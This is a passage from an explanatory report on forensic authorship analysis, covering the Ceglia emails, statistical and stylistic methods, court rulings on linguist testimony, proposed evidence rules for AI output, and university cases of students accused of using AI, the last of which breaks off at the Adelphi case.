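The small counts are the clearest problem. The two sets together contain three uses of "internet", and only the disputed one is in lower case. If one person wrote all three and varied at random, the odd one would fall in the disputed excerpts one time in three. The commas are stronger evidence. Of 18 if-clauses, five lack a comma, including all three disputed ones. If one writer had left out five commas at random, all three disputed clauses would lack one in 10 of 816 possible arrangements, or 1.2% of the time.

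But 1.2% is only impressive if the analyst decided to look at if-clauses before reading the emails. Several readers of the blog asked whether McMenamin chose the markers after seeing where the two sets differed. A linguist who can choose among a hundred habits should expect about one of them to differ this sharply by chance, even if one person wrote everything.

Hardaker finds the overall pattern of differences relatively compelling but raises problems with individual markers. Zuckerberg's software may have capitalized "Internet" automatically. The report also doesn't say how many apostrophes the known emails needed, so "always correct" could describe two cases or two hundred. The two odd ellipses come at the beginning and end of excerpts, so Ceglia's lawyers may have added them to mark a cut, which would remove one of the nine differences. In McMenamin's favor, a reader of the blog argued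 that a good computer science student would have known the difference between "the Internet" and "an internet", so the capital may have been deliberate.

Carole Chaski, a linguist who develops software for identifying authors, objected to the whole approach. In her tests, the features that stylistic analysts use were unreliable because they varied more within one person's writing than between people. She recommends at least 2,000 words or 100 sentences per author. The email of February 6 has about 130 words, and 11 excerpts of that length would total only about 1,400. Chaski's method competes with McMenamin's, so it would help for someone else to repeat her tests, though she writes that other researchers have reached the same result.

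Lawrence Solan, a lawyer and linguist, was more cautious. He thought McMenamin might well be right that nine differences in so little text indicated two authors. But the report didn't seem to him to rest on research that had tested the method on texts by known authors and measured how often it was right. Without such research, he wrote, we can't be sure.

The weakness mattered less in court than it would in a scientific paper, because Ceglia had to prove that the emails were genuine. A linguist who couldn't rule out Zuckerberg as the author would not have helped him do that.

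### How common is the habit?

McMenamin gave no figures for how many email writers share each marker. A statistician who commented on the blog pointed out that without them, nobody can tell how strong the evidence from a match or a difference is.

Suppose the disputed emails contain a marker that a suspect uses in 90% of comparable texts. If 2% of other writers use it, the likelihood ratio for the suspect's authorship is 90/2, or 45. If 40% of other writers use it, the ratio is 90/40, or 2.25. Starting from even odds, the rare marker raises the probability that the suspect is the author to 98%, and the common one raises it to 69%. An expert who reports only that the marker appears in both the disputed emails and the suspect's known writing doesn't distinguish between these cases.

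A common marker is stronger evidence than a rare one when it counts against the suspect's authorship, as nine of McMenamin's did. Suppose the disputed emails contain a marker that the suspect would use in only 1% of comparable texts. If 40% of other writers use it, the ratio in favor of another author is 40. If only 2% use it, the ratio is 2, because the habit would be surprising from almost anybody. So McMenamin's markers aren't flawed just because they are ordinary, though that makes them look unscientific. Ordinary habits are useful for excluding someone who reliably doesn't have them.

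It is hard to show that a suspect reliably avoids a form such as the lower-case "internet." Zuckerberg's two capitalized uses are far too few to establish this, because a writer who uses lower case half the time would still capitalize the word twice in a row one time in four. If Zuckerberg used lower case 50% of the time and everyone else 40%, the ratio of their rate to his would be 0.8, and the lower-case "internet" in the disputed email would be very slight evidence that he did write it.

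The two similarities are nearly worthless as evidence because so many people begin an email with "Sorry" or end one with "Thanks!" that the ratio is close to 1. McMenamin was right to give them little weight.

### What a sounder analysis would involve

A better analysis would first state who might have written the emails if Zuckerberg didn't. If the alternative is "some other person", the analyst needs to know how people in general write emails. If it is Ceglia, as Facebook argued, the analyst needs Ceglia's emails. A reader of the blog asked why nobody had compared them. Southwell quotes a genuine email that Ceglia sent his lawyer in March 2004, which contains "when your ready" and "Ill send page two next I should be here for the next hour". The disputed emails have the same kinds of faults, which here are two apostrophe mistakes and a run-on sentence. This is weak evidence, because many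 people type like that, and it came out after McMenamin had filed his report. But a few dozen such emails would have allowed a direct comparison of the two possible authors.

Linguists have to estimate the general habits of email writers from a reference corpus that matches the disputed texts in genre and date. Students in 2004 wrote emails differently from essays, and fewer people capitalize "Internet" now than did then. Researchers on email authorship have often used messages from the energy company Enron. These are the right genre and nearly the right date, but office workers at a large company may punctuate more carefully than a student writing about a website. The choice of reference corpus can decide a case, and it is also disputed in the example of a French novel discussed below.

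The analyst should also choose the features before comparing the texts, either from earlier research or by listing the habits in the disputed emails before seeing the known ones. Selznick (2024) reports in the law review article *Forensic Linguistics* that some linguists reduce bias by having more than one person do the work and by varying which set they read first.

The analyst can then estimate the likelihood ratio from a test on known cases. The analyst collects emails from several hundred students, takes 35 from each as the "known" set, and compares each set with 11 other emails, written either by the same student or by a different one. If nine or more of the 11 markers differ in 3% of the same-student comparisons and 45% of the different-student comparisons, then finding that many differences has a likelihood ratio of 45/3, or 15, in favor of a different author. A judge who starts from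 even odds should then be 94% sure that Zuckerberg didn't write the emails. A judge who starts out thinking, from the other evidence, that he is ten times as likely to have written them as not should be only 60% sure. The linguist should report the ratio of 15 and the error rates, and leave the starting odds to the judge.

Testing the whole procedure also accounts for markers that aren't independent. Missing apostrophes, missing commas and run-on sentences may all come from typing in a hurry, so multiplying their separate ratios would exaggerate the evidence. In the test, hurried students would make all these errors together, which would raise the count of same-author differences.

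### Reading closely and counting

McMenamin belongs to the stylistic school of authorship analysis, whose members look for distinctive choices at every level, from spelling to how a message ends. Chaski belongs to the statistical school, whose members count features and compute how similar texts are. In *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, a review of how the new models affect the field, Mikros (2025) singles out Delta, a statistical method John Burrows published in 2002, as particularly influential. Delta uses the most frequent words, such as "the" and "of", because writers seldom control how often they use them.

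For each word, the analyst works out how many standard deviations its frequency in a text lies above or below the average in a reference corpus. This is the word's z-score. Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of the disputed text and those of a candidate author, over n words:

Δ = (1/n) × Σ |z(word i, disputed text) − z(word i, candidate)|

Suppose "the" makes up 5% of the words in the reference corpus, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. It makes up 6% of the disputed text, 5.5% of Anna's writing and 4% of Ben's. The z-scores are 2, 1 and −2, so the gap from the disputed text is 1 for Anna and 4 for Ben. One word isn't enough to identify an author, so the analyst repeats this for a hundred or more words. The candidate with the smallest average gap is the most likely author among those compared. This method also depends on the reference corpus, which supplies the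 averages and standard deviations.

The great advantage of statistical methods is that other people can repeat them and measure how often they fail. Chaski reports that in 23 of 27 cases her software told the candidate authors apart with 93% to 100% accuracy on writing of known origin. When the accuracy is too low, she doesn't judge the disputed document. But an error rate measured on one set of texts may not hold for others. Mikros describes a comparison in which the same people wrote on the same topics in English and Greek, and software identified the authors noticeably better in English.

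Stylistic analysis can work on texts too short for useful word-frequency statistics. Selznick gives the example of a ransom note of about 60 words from the 1932 Lindbergh kidnapping. The writer capitalizes "Mony", as German does with nouns, puts the dollar sign after the number, and writes "anyding" for "anything" and "gut" for "good". A linguist can reasonably infer from these features that the writer's first language was probably German, which narrows the field of suspects but doesn't identify the writer.

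Selznick quotes McMenamin's defense of close reading, that an analyst who counts before describing may treat a choice as random when it follows a rule. For example, a commenter on the blog normally writes "cannot" but uses "can not" for emphasis. Counting the two forms would make the commenter look inconsistent, but a linguist who read the sentences would see the pattern.

Solan has written that the more intuitive experts are "not provably less reliable" than those who use algorithms. That is a weak endorsement, and Chaski, whose own tests found the stylistic features unreliable, would presumably dispute it. A tested statistical method seems clearly better when there are thousands of words from each candidate. With only 11 email excerpts, neither approach could do much more than suggest an author, and a statistical analyst would probably have declined to give a verdict. Judges have had to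 decide how far linguists may go in such cases, as in United States v. Van Wyk, which the next section covers.

Both schools also assume that idiolects exist and are stable enough to recognize. *Forensic Linguistics* (Shim, 2022), a critical history of the field, argues that linguists have never settled whether this is true and that statistics only makes the assumption look rigorous. Shim points out that when the FBI linked Theodore Kaczynski to the Unabomber's writings by their language, the linguist Robin Lakoff attacked the FBI's method in an affidavit, although she doubted that linguistics itself was a science.

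Mikros describes a theoretical argument for the other side, Andrea Nini's proposal that people store language in ready-made chunks, from parts of words to whole phrases, and that everyone's stock is different because everyone has heard and read different things. On this account, an idiolect changes over a lifetime, so the date of the known writings matters. Nini's proposal would also explain why a combination of ordinary phrases can identify someone. Twelve items, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", together linked the Unabomber's manifesto to Kaczynski.

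### When the rival author is a language model

In 2011, if Zuckerberg had not written the disputed emails, another person had. In a similar dispute today, a language model could also have written them, which would make each step of the analysis harder.

A language model has no lifetime of writing habits to compare. Its prose depends on the version, the instructions and the examples in the prompt, and millions of people use the same model. An analyst can generate as many "known" texts as needed, rather than relying on 35 emails, but they are useful only if the prompt resembles the one that somebody may have used. Mikros reports that models by default write more standardized grammar than people do. That helps distinguish their text from Ceglia's, with its run-on sentences, but not from the work of a careful writer or from edited text.

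A forger could also give a model the 35 real Zuckerberg emails and ask for another, and the model would have little trouble copying their use of "cannot", capital letters and commas. In the invented example above, the best evidence of identity was a rare marker that matched the suspect's writing, with a likelihood ratio of 45. If the alternative author is a model that has seen the suspect's emails and copies the marker 80% of the time, the ratio falls to 90/80, or about 1.1, and the marker is almost no help in identifying the author.

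Mikros had GPT-4o imitate literary authors, and its imitations of each author resembled one another but could still be distinguished from the author's real work. In other research he reviewed, models struggled to reproduce ordinary people's styles from a few samples. But an older model's failures are poor evidence about a newer one. In the Japanese study by Zaitsu and colleagues, o1's writing was already closer to human writing than GPT-4o's was.

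The differences that McMenamin relied on are also weaker evidence when a writer may have used a model. If Zuckerberg had asked a model to polish his emails, they would have had the model's punctuation but still been his for the purposes of the lawsuit. The known writings may be polished as well, so an analyst who compares a student's disputed essay with earlier homework has to ask whether the student used a model for the homework.

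The last difficulty is that the list of possible authors has no end. Delta always produces a nearest candidate, even when the true author isn't among those compared. If the analyst tests Anna, Ben and ChatGPT, Delta will attribute a text by Claude to one of them. Mikros cites a classifier that distinguishes code by GPT-4.1 from code by the closely related GPT-4o more than 97% of the time, so models leave recognizable traces. But high accuracy among known models doesn't show how well a classifier will handle a model it wasn't trained on, and Ozaman's detector caught far less text by the Kazakh-adapted models than by those in its training data.

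The claim "a model wrote it" therefore combines several hypotheses, one for each model, and the strength of the evidence for it depends on how the analyst weights them. Suppose a phrase occurs in 30% of comparable texts by one model, 2% of those by other models, and 3% of those by people. An analyst who thinks the first model writes half of all machine-generated essays expects the phrase in 16% of them, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 5. An analyst who thinks it writes a tenth expects the phrase in 4.8%, which gives a ratio of 1.6. The ratios differ only because the analysts disagree about which chatbots students use.

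## United States v. Van Wyk: what courts let a linguist conclude

McMenamin never had to defend the word "probable" before a jury, because Ceglia's suit ended without a trial. In American courts, a judge decides beforehand whether jurors may hear an expert, and can admit only part of the testimony. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (Bassler, 2000), a federal judge in New Jersey let an FBI agent show the jury how threatening letters resembled the defendant's known writing, but did not let the agent say that the defendant had written them.

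### Twenty-two letters

Four women received threatening documents between 1993 and 1998, and prosecutors accused Roy Van Wyk of conspiring to send them. The government's expert was James Fitzgerald, an FBI agent who had worked on the Unabomber case.

Fitzgerald sorted 22 letters by whether their author was known and whether they were typed or handwritten, then read them to get a "feel" for the writing. He color-coded punctuation and spelling, threats, interesting phrases, and commonly confused words such as "there" and "their". He then charted which usages were correct and which were peculiar to the writer. In some of the disputed typed letters, for example, the writer left out apostrophes or typed a comma or quotation mark instead. Fitzgerald used no statistics, and only two other law enforcement officers reviewed his results.

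Bassler let the jury hear Fitzgerald's comparison of the texts, but not his use of evidence from outside them or his conclusion that Van Wyk had written all the disputed letters.

The outside evidence included Van Wyk's history and what the four women had in common. Bassler agreed with the defense that Fitzgerald was in effect arguing that Van Wyk wrote the letters because he was an aggressor, when the jury had to decide whether he was the aggressor because he wrote them. The jurors had also already heard that evidence, so they might have counted it twice. If the other evidence makes the odds 4 to 1 that a defendant wrote a letter, and the language has a likelihood ratio of 5, the combined odds should be 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. An expert who has taken the other evidence into account will testify to 20 to 1. Jurors who think that figure comes from the language alone will multiply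 it by their own 4 and reach 80 to 1, or about 99%.

### The tests a judge applies

For most of the twentieth century, federal courts followed *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision that admitted scientific evidence only if scientists in the field generally accepted the method. Selznick lists Illinois, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington among the states that still use this test.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made general acceptance one of five considerations for federal judges. The others are whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often it errs, and whether standards control its use.

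Courts then disagreed about whether *Daubert* covered experts who aren't scientists. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court held that judges must check the reliability of every kind of expert, but may choose which of the *Daubert* questions fit. For example, the Court said a judge could ask whether others in the trade would accept the preparation of a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odors at a sniff.

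Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets out these duties. Expert testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Since 2023, the rule has also stated that the side offering the expert must show that all this is more likely than not. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), who chairs the committee, explains that it wanted the change because many courts had been leaving these requirements to the jury, as questions of how much weight an expert deserved, when the judge should have settled them first.

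Rule 403 separately lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value.

### Why Bassler separated observation from conclusion

The defense objected that Fitzgerald had no degree in linguistics, had begun specialized training only in 1998, and had done at most twelve authorship analyses. Bassler accepted him as an expert anyway, because he had studied texts weekly or even daily for five years and the courts in that region set a low bar for qualifications.

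Bassler doubted the method because neither Fitzgerald nor the government could give an error rate, say how many samples an analyst needs, or point to meaningful peer review. The government cited only one publication, a 1993 article by McMenamin, and Bassler could not tell whether it was "merely self-legitimized".

Since no court had settled the question, Bassler looked to rulings on handwriting, a field with the same weaknesses. In *United States v. Hines* (1999), a judge let a handwriting expert compare a robbery note with the defendant's writing but did not let the expert name the defendant as its author. Judges in two other cases set the same limit, but a federal appeals court let an examiner name the author in *United States v. Paul* (1999).

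The line between observation and opinion makes sense because jurors can check for themselves whether an apostrophe is missing, but not how often Fitzgerald is wrong. Bassler thought that an opinion from an FBI agent with the title of expert would seem more objective than the method justified, so he excluded it under Rule 403.

But Bassler also let Fitzgerald tell the jury how often he had seen a particular writing habit. The strength of a match depends largely on how many other writers share the habit, and nobody had measured that, so the jury heard the least tested part of the analysis. In a 2012 murder trial that Shim describes, the linguist Robert Leonard testified that the writer of the disputed letters used contractions in negative statements but not in positive ones, a habit he had found nowhere else. A juror who believed this could easily infer an author without Leonard naming one.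 The jury convicted the defendant in 45 minutes, though the other evidence against him was also strong.

### The *Daubert* questions, one at a time

Selznick cites a comparison of 39 computational methods of identifying authors, in which a weighted combination of methods distinguished between two possible authors up to 97% of the time, given long enough samples. Selznick doesn't think stylistic analysis can be tested this way, because every linguist applies it differently. That seems too pessimistic, since anyone could count a linguist's mistakes on letters by known authors, however the linguist reaches a verdict.

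Linguists of both schools publish in respected journals, but peer review of an article about stylistic analysis doesn't check an analyst's report in a particular case. Nobody outside the FBI had reviewed Fitzgerald's reports.

An accuracy figure applies only to particular conditions, such as a given number of possible authors and amount of text. Selznick adds that genre matters and is hard to include in the calculation. A linguist who compares a disputed text message with someone's journal articles will make more mistakes than one who compares it with that person's other text messages. The 97% figure would therefore be a poor guide to how often an analyst errs on a few threatening letters.

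Linguists haven't agreed on standards for which markers to use or how to find them in short texts. McMenamin himself has written that the field must reconcile analysts who choose their markers in advance with those who look for them in the disputed writings. Selznick points to the Association for Linguistic Evidence, whose members can become fellows by publishing research and presenting it at conferences. Fellowship is evidence of a research record, but it doesn't control how a fellow analyzes a case. Some linguists also use a five-step scale, from "not distinctive" to "exceptionally distinctive", to describe how likely two writers are to share features. Unless they count the features in a reference corpus, two linguists can easily choose different steps for the same evidence.

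Whether stylistic analysis is generally accepted depends on whom the judge asks. Stylistic and computational linguists criticize each other's methods, while police forces use stylistic analysis regularly. Selznick counts police use in the method's favor, as evidence that people other than its practitioners rely on it. Bassler saw approval by law enforcement alone as a reason for doubt. Bassler's view is more convincing, because an investigator can drop a bad lead, while a jury that trusts a bad identification may convict the wrong person. In *United States v. Clifford*, an earlier case about threatening letters, the government acknowledged that linguistic analysis was only an investigative tool and not a positive means of identification.

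Selznick would ask these five questions only of computational linguists. Stylistic linguists would count as experts with "other specialized knowledge", like fraud examiners and actuaries, and judges would ask about their training, their care and whether they had considered other explanations. This approach follows *Kumho Tire* and allows for cases with too little text for statistical analysis, but it also means that judges would ask easier questions about the less tested method. Judges can reasonably excuse an expert from giving an error rate when nobody could measure one, but authorship is a matter of fact, so researchers can measure how often a linguist gets it right.

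### What other judges allowed

Judges have drawn the line in different places, as these rulings discussed by Selznick and Shim show.

| Case | Who offered the linguist, or kind of case | What the linguist could say |
|---|---|---|
| *Hearst* (1976) | Defense in a criminal trial | Nothing |
| *Van Wyk* (2000) | Prosecution | Similarities and how common they are |
| *Zajac* (2010) | Prosecution | Similarities |
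| *Fahlman* (2012) | Dispute over a will | The dead person did not write a letter |
| *Coleman* (2014) | Prosecution | Similarities, with a second linguist on differences |
| *Masters* (2019) | Prisoner challenging a conviction | The prisoner probably did not write the documents |
| *Kleiman* (2020) | Civil suit | An opinion on authorship |

The judge in *Hearst* excluded psycholinguistic testimony because the field lacked the general acceptance that *Frye* required, and because the main issue was the defendant's state of mind, not who wrote the documents.

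Fitzgerald was also the witness in *U.S. v. Zajac* (Waddoups, 2010), which involved three messages and three envelopes. By then he had a master's degree in linguistics. After a four-day hearing, the judge found him qualified and accepted that experience could support his method, but still limited his testimony to similarities despite his better credentials.

In *Kleiman*, Leonard could go further. Selznick describes the permitted opinion as saying that the disputed and known documents probably shared an author. Shim quotes it as saying that the disputed documents were "consistent with" the defendant's language patterns, which is a much weaker claim, since a text can be consistent with the habits of thousands of people. The judge knew that linguists disagreed about the best method but left that for the jury to weigh, whereas Bassler had treated similar doubts as a reason to exclude the conclusion.

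The 2023 amendment should make the approach in *Kleiman* harder to defend. A judge can still leave an academic debate to the jury, but the side offering a linguist now clearly has to satisfy the judge that the method is reliable. Selznick also reports that recent courts left it to cross-examination to test whether an expert had concluded more than the evidence supports. The amendment seems to return that kind of question to the judge.

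The linguist's conclusion matters too. The experts in *Fahlman* and *Masters* testified that a particular person had not written a text. To rule someone out as the author, a linguist has to know that person's writing habits well. Identifying someone as the author also requires knowing how many other people might share those habits.

The kind of case may matter too. In all three rulings that limited linguists to describing similarities, prosecutors wanted to use the testimony against a defendant. The rulings that allowed an opinion on authorship either came in civil disputes or helped a prisoner. Judges may be more cautious when a mistake could send someone to prison. But seven rulings are too few to establish a pattern, and Selznick notes that many linguists testify in cases that never produce a published opinion.

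### Does the evidence need a unique style?

Shim thinks language experts may be able to do no more than point out similarities and differences, because nobody has shown that idiolects are unique. Similarities may come from the topic or genre, and an analyst without a fixed procedure may favor features that confirm a first impression. Shim's example is the Unabomber's phrase "eat your cake and have it too", which he used to describe something impossible. Theodore Kaczynski had used the same unusual word order in his known writing, so it looked like a personal quirk, but it also appeared occasionally in the press.

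Shim also argues that forensic linguists built their field for the courts, so a court's approval is weak evidence that it works. This weakens Selznick's argument that several courts have already found stylistic analysis reliable enough. If those judges relied on earlier rulings rather than tests, additional rulings are not further evidence that the method is reliable.

Selznick's best reply is that an expert doesn't need to find something unique. About 40 million people have the rarest blood type, but if the police have three suspects and only one has the type found at the scene, the blood is strong evidence. Similarly, suppose only three people could have written a letter, and all three are equally likely. The letter contains a set of habits that one of them always shows and the other two each show 5% of the time. The probability that the one who always shows them wrote the letter is 1/(1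 + 0.05 + 0.05), or 91%, even though millions of other people may have the same habits.

Using style to choose among suspects works only if the list of suspects is complete, and a language model that can imitate the first suspect may belong on it. Shim's criticism therefore refutes the claim that style can identify one person out of everyone, but not the weaker claim that it can help a jury choose among a few.

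### An expert reader on the witness stand

Suppose an editor who has corrected chatbot drafts for three years testifies that a disputed report is machine-generated. Nobody has measured the editor's accuracy. Experience counts as a qualification under Rule 702, so the lack of a degree wouldn't disqualify the editor, just as it didn't disqualify Fitzgerald.

The *Daubert* questions are harder. Nobody has tested the editor, though it would be easy, so there is no error rate. Peer-reviewed research on other people's skill can't substitute for testing the editor, because most of the experienced candidates Russell and colleagues screened didn't qualify for their panel. There is no standard for how many suspicious phrases are enough, and researchers disagree about how well people can recognize machine text. A judge who followed *Van Wyk* would probably let the editor point out features of the report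 and say how often they appear in chatbot drafts, but not conclude that a chatbot wrote it.

That compromise works less well for machine-generated text than it did in *Van Wyk*. Bassler assumed that jurors could draw their own conclusions from the similarities, but the ordinary readers Jakesch and colleagues tested did little better than guessing and misread some of the clues. Jurors who hear only a list of features may therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

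A linguistics professor has better credentials than a frequent chatbot user, but might be a worse witness on machine text. Selznick suggests asking whether studies show that an expert decides more reliably than lay people, and finds no such studies for stylistic linguists who identify human authors. Studies of machine text have found that some frequent chatbot users do decide more reliably. The 72 linguists whom Casal and Kessler tested did poorly.

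The best remedy would be to test the editor before the hearing on human texts and texts by current models, all of the same kind and length as the report. If the editor judged 300 human texts without a false accusation, the court could be about 95% confident that the false positive rate was below 1%. The models must be current because Annotator 3, one of the five frequent users, was excellent on three sets of articles but then missed nearly all of those by o1-pro.

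### An expert with a detector score

Another witness might be a computer scientist who ran the report through a detector. This witness can usually answer the question about error rates, because vendors and researchers publish them, but those rates may not apply to the disputed text. As Ozaman's tests showed, an error rate measured on English essays could badly mislead a court about a Kazakh one. Rule 702 requires experts to apply their methods reliably to the facts of the case, and an expert who can't show that someone tested the detector on similar writing should fail that requirement.

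Commercial detectors raise further problems under the other questions. Outside researchers can test a detector's results, but they can't review a model the company keeps secret. The company also sets the threshold and can change the software, so the same report might get a different score next month. Many universities use detectors, but their use is no better evidence of scientific acceptance than the FBI's use of stylistic analysis.

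The *Van Wyk* compromise is also hard to apply to detectors. Fitzgerald could show the jury a missing apostrophe without saying who had left it out. Most detectors give only a score, so if the judge excludes the conclusion, the jury has nothing to examine. Some detectors, such as Creo and Ranganath's TELL, mark suspicious passages, but TELL's explanations weren't always true, even when they were convincing.

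The expert could still describe the strength of the evidence and leave the conclusion to the jury. For example, the expert might say that the detector flags 80% of machine-generated reports like this one and 1% of human ones, so a flag is 80 times as likely for a machine-written report as for a human one. That is more useful than reporting a score of "95% AI", which jurors could easily mistake for a 95% probability that the accused used a chatbot.

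### Proposed Rule 707

Both of these witnesses have to satisfy Rule 702. But a party might offer a detector's report without an expert, for example through a manager who pasted an employee's text into a website and printed the result. Furman explains that Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply to a lay witness who merely "pressed the button". Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standards to the software's output in such cases.

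The rule's original draft covered "machine-generated" evidence, which meant the output of any machine and not just text by a language model. Many critics found the term too broad. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Some critics thought the rule addressed no existing problem. One witness, in a hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026), had found no case as of January 2026 in which anyone had tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. That search may have missed detectors, since most of them classify text and don't generate any. Other critics feared that the rule would encourage people to offer AI evidence without experts. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that courts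 can already admit it that way.

On May 7, 2026, the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it. The new version covers "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A detector predicts whether a text is machine-generated, so its output would almost certainly fall under the rule if someone offered it at trial without an expert. If an expert relied on the score, Rule 702 would apply instead. The rule concerns output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it, so it would not cover the disputed essay or email merely because a chatbot wrote it.

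Under the revised draft, the side offering a detector's report would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the proposed note to the rule, judges would also consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether the system has been validated in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have access to it. A school that used an English-trained detector on a Kazakh essay would fail the first two criteria. The rule would bind only federal courts, so a university hearing could accept the same report without an expert.

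The committee would have to publish the revised draft for comment again before adopting it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee planned to consult technology experts in the fall. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by the advocacy group LCJ, describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

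The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for fabricated evidence, including text. Under the draft, if one side in a modern version of the Ceglia case said that a chatbot wrote the emails, it would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated them. The other side would then have to show that the emails were more likely than not authentic. Neither the draft nor its note specifies whether a detector score alone would be enough for the first step. If it were, a party with an unreliable detector could make its opponent prove the authenticity of a genuine email.

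## Students accused of using AI in Minnesota and New York

Universities don't have to apply *Daubert* or Rule 702, so a disciplinary panel can expel a student because it believes professors who say they recognize ChatGPT's writing. If the student sues, a court will usually ask whether the university followed a fair procedure and had a reasonable basis for its decision, not who wrote the text. In two recent American cases, one judge upheld an expulsion and another overturned an order to attend a workshop on plagiarism.

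### The exam in Minnesota

In August 2024 Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, took an eight-hour exam that students must pass before starting a dissertation. He took it remotely while traveling in Morocco, according to TechSpot. He could use notes, papers and books, but the instructions prohibited AI tools such as ChatGPT.

Four professors graded the exam and came to suspect that Yang had used AI. The law firm LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025) summarizes their reasons. His answers didn't resemble his previous writing and contained ideas that the course hadn't covered. ChatGPT's answers to the same questions had nearly identical examples and phrasing, and several passages matched exactly. The graders also thought he had probably used ChatGPT to draft answers to a practice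 exam. One of them, Peter Huckfeldt, wrote that the similarities seemed "extremely unlikely to be coincidental", according to Minnesota Daily's *Ph.D. student sues UMN, files human rights complaint after AI plagiarism expulsion*.

The professors had all taught Yang, and they compared the exam with two other samples of his writing. These details come from MPR News, as quoted at length in *Student Says He Was Expelled Over False Accusation of AI Use*, an article in The Cheat Sheet, a newsletter about academic cheating that sides firmly with the university. The university also ran Yang's writing through GPTZero, a commercial detector. It classified a sample from two years earlier as human-written with high confidence. It gave one exam answer an 89% probability of being machine-generated and a second answer a 19% probability.

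The hearing also covered an October 2023 incident in which Yang handed in homework containing the words "make it more casual, like a foreign student write but no ai". He told the professor, Susan Mason, that he used ChatGPT to check his English and had wanted it to shorten his answer, but she wasn't convinced. The university dropped that case but warned him that it might count in any later one.

### Yang's account and Dowd's

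Yang denies using AI on the exam. He accuses one of the graders, Hannah Neprash, of altering ChatGPT's answer by removing a summary paragraph, a header and the bold type. A court filing called these "trivial differences, even if intentionally made". He also objects that she gave the other graders a PDF instead of a link to the original conversation, so nobody could check it. In Racket's *Did This Student Cheat, or Does the U Have a Weird Vendetta* (2025), he says he put the question to ChatGPT himself and couldn't reproduce the evidence. TechSpot reports that he attributes the similarities to ChatGPT drawing on the same reference material as he did.

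Yang also argued that detectors are biased against non-native writers of English, which is true of only some detectors. His university-provided advocate, Roxanne Krietzman, pointed out that the suspicious question made up only 6.6% of the exam and that the detector scored his other answers below 30%.

Bryan Dowd, Yang's academic advisor, had taught at the university for more than 40 years. In a letter, he wrote that Yang was "the best-read student" he had met there and that there was no strong evidence of cheating. He also wrote that the department had tried to expel Yang before, and that the university had ended up apologizing to Yang. At the hearing, he called expulsion "an odd punishment" for something as hard to establish as a match between ChatGPT's answer and a student's.

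Dowd and the graders knew different things. Dowd knew Yang's ability, which makes it less likely that Yang needed help, but he told MPR that he had never used ChatGPT and thought AI use was impossible to detect. Unlike the 72 linguists who judged abstracts, the graders had ChatGPT's answers to refer to. But the university relied on the graders' judgment even though nobody seems to have measured how often they are right about machine-generated text.

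### What the panel and the courts decided

Five professors and students heard the case in November 2024. When Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers during the hearing, the chair stopped him, saying that the panel "does not create new evidence". The panel decided unanimously that Yang had more likely than not used AI, and the university expelled him. A vice provost rejected his appeal. Yang lost his right to stay in the United States as a student, which he compared to the death penalty in MPR News' *‘A death penalty’* (2025).

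The panel said it had not relied on detector scores. Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that the panel trusted the graders' ability to identify machine-written work and pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony as evidence. Missing citations and excuses are weaker evidence than exact matches with ChatGPT's answers, because students who write their own exams also forget citations and contradict themselves under pressure.

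Yang sued in federal court on January 8, 2025. Judge Jeffrey Bryan denied his first requests for an injunction two days later, according to the docket in PacerMonitor's *Yang v. University of Minnesota* (2025). On February 19, Bryan struck another request because Yang hadn't filed the required papers, and noted that the court had refused a nearly identical one a week earlier (Bryan, 2025, *Haishan Yang v. Hannah Neprash*).

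The court dismissed the suit on October 31, 2025. To show that the expulsion itself was unconstitutional, Yang had to prove that officials acted in bad faith or departed substantially from accepted academic norms, and the court found that he had not. It also found that he had received notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal, and that his procedural complaint was premature because he still had remedies under state law. LCW describes the dismissal as without prejudice, which would let him sue again, while Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (2025) reports that the court dismissed the first claim with prejudice. Both accounts are right if the court left only the procedural claim open.

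Yang then lost in the Minnesota Court of Appeals on February 2, 2026. He had objected to limits on his cross-examination, to the detector score, to the use of a dismissed allegation, and to receiving a link to some of the ChatGPT evidence only at the end of the hearing. The court said he had known about the AI evidence for months and had been able to challenge it. It upheld the finding because substantial evidence supported it, a standard that can be met even if the judges would have decided differently. Yang's other cases include a suit against a professor, filed in December 2024, and one over access to university data. Some of his other cases were still open that month, but Brown doesn't specify which.

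### The essay at Adelphi

Orion Newby was a first-year student at Adelphi University, a private university on Long Island, and belonged to a support program for students with autism and similar conditions. In November 2024, after getting help from one of the program's tutors, he handed in an essay for a world civilization course. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him for using AI. The decision that ended the case, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), describes what happened next.

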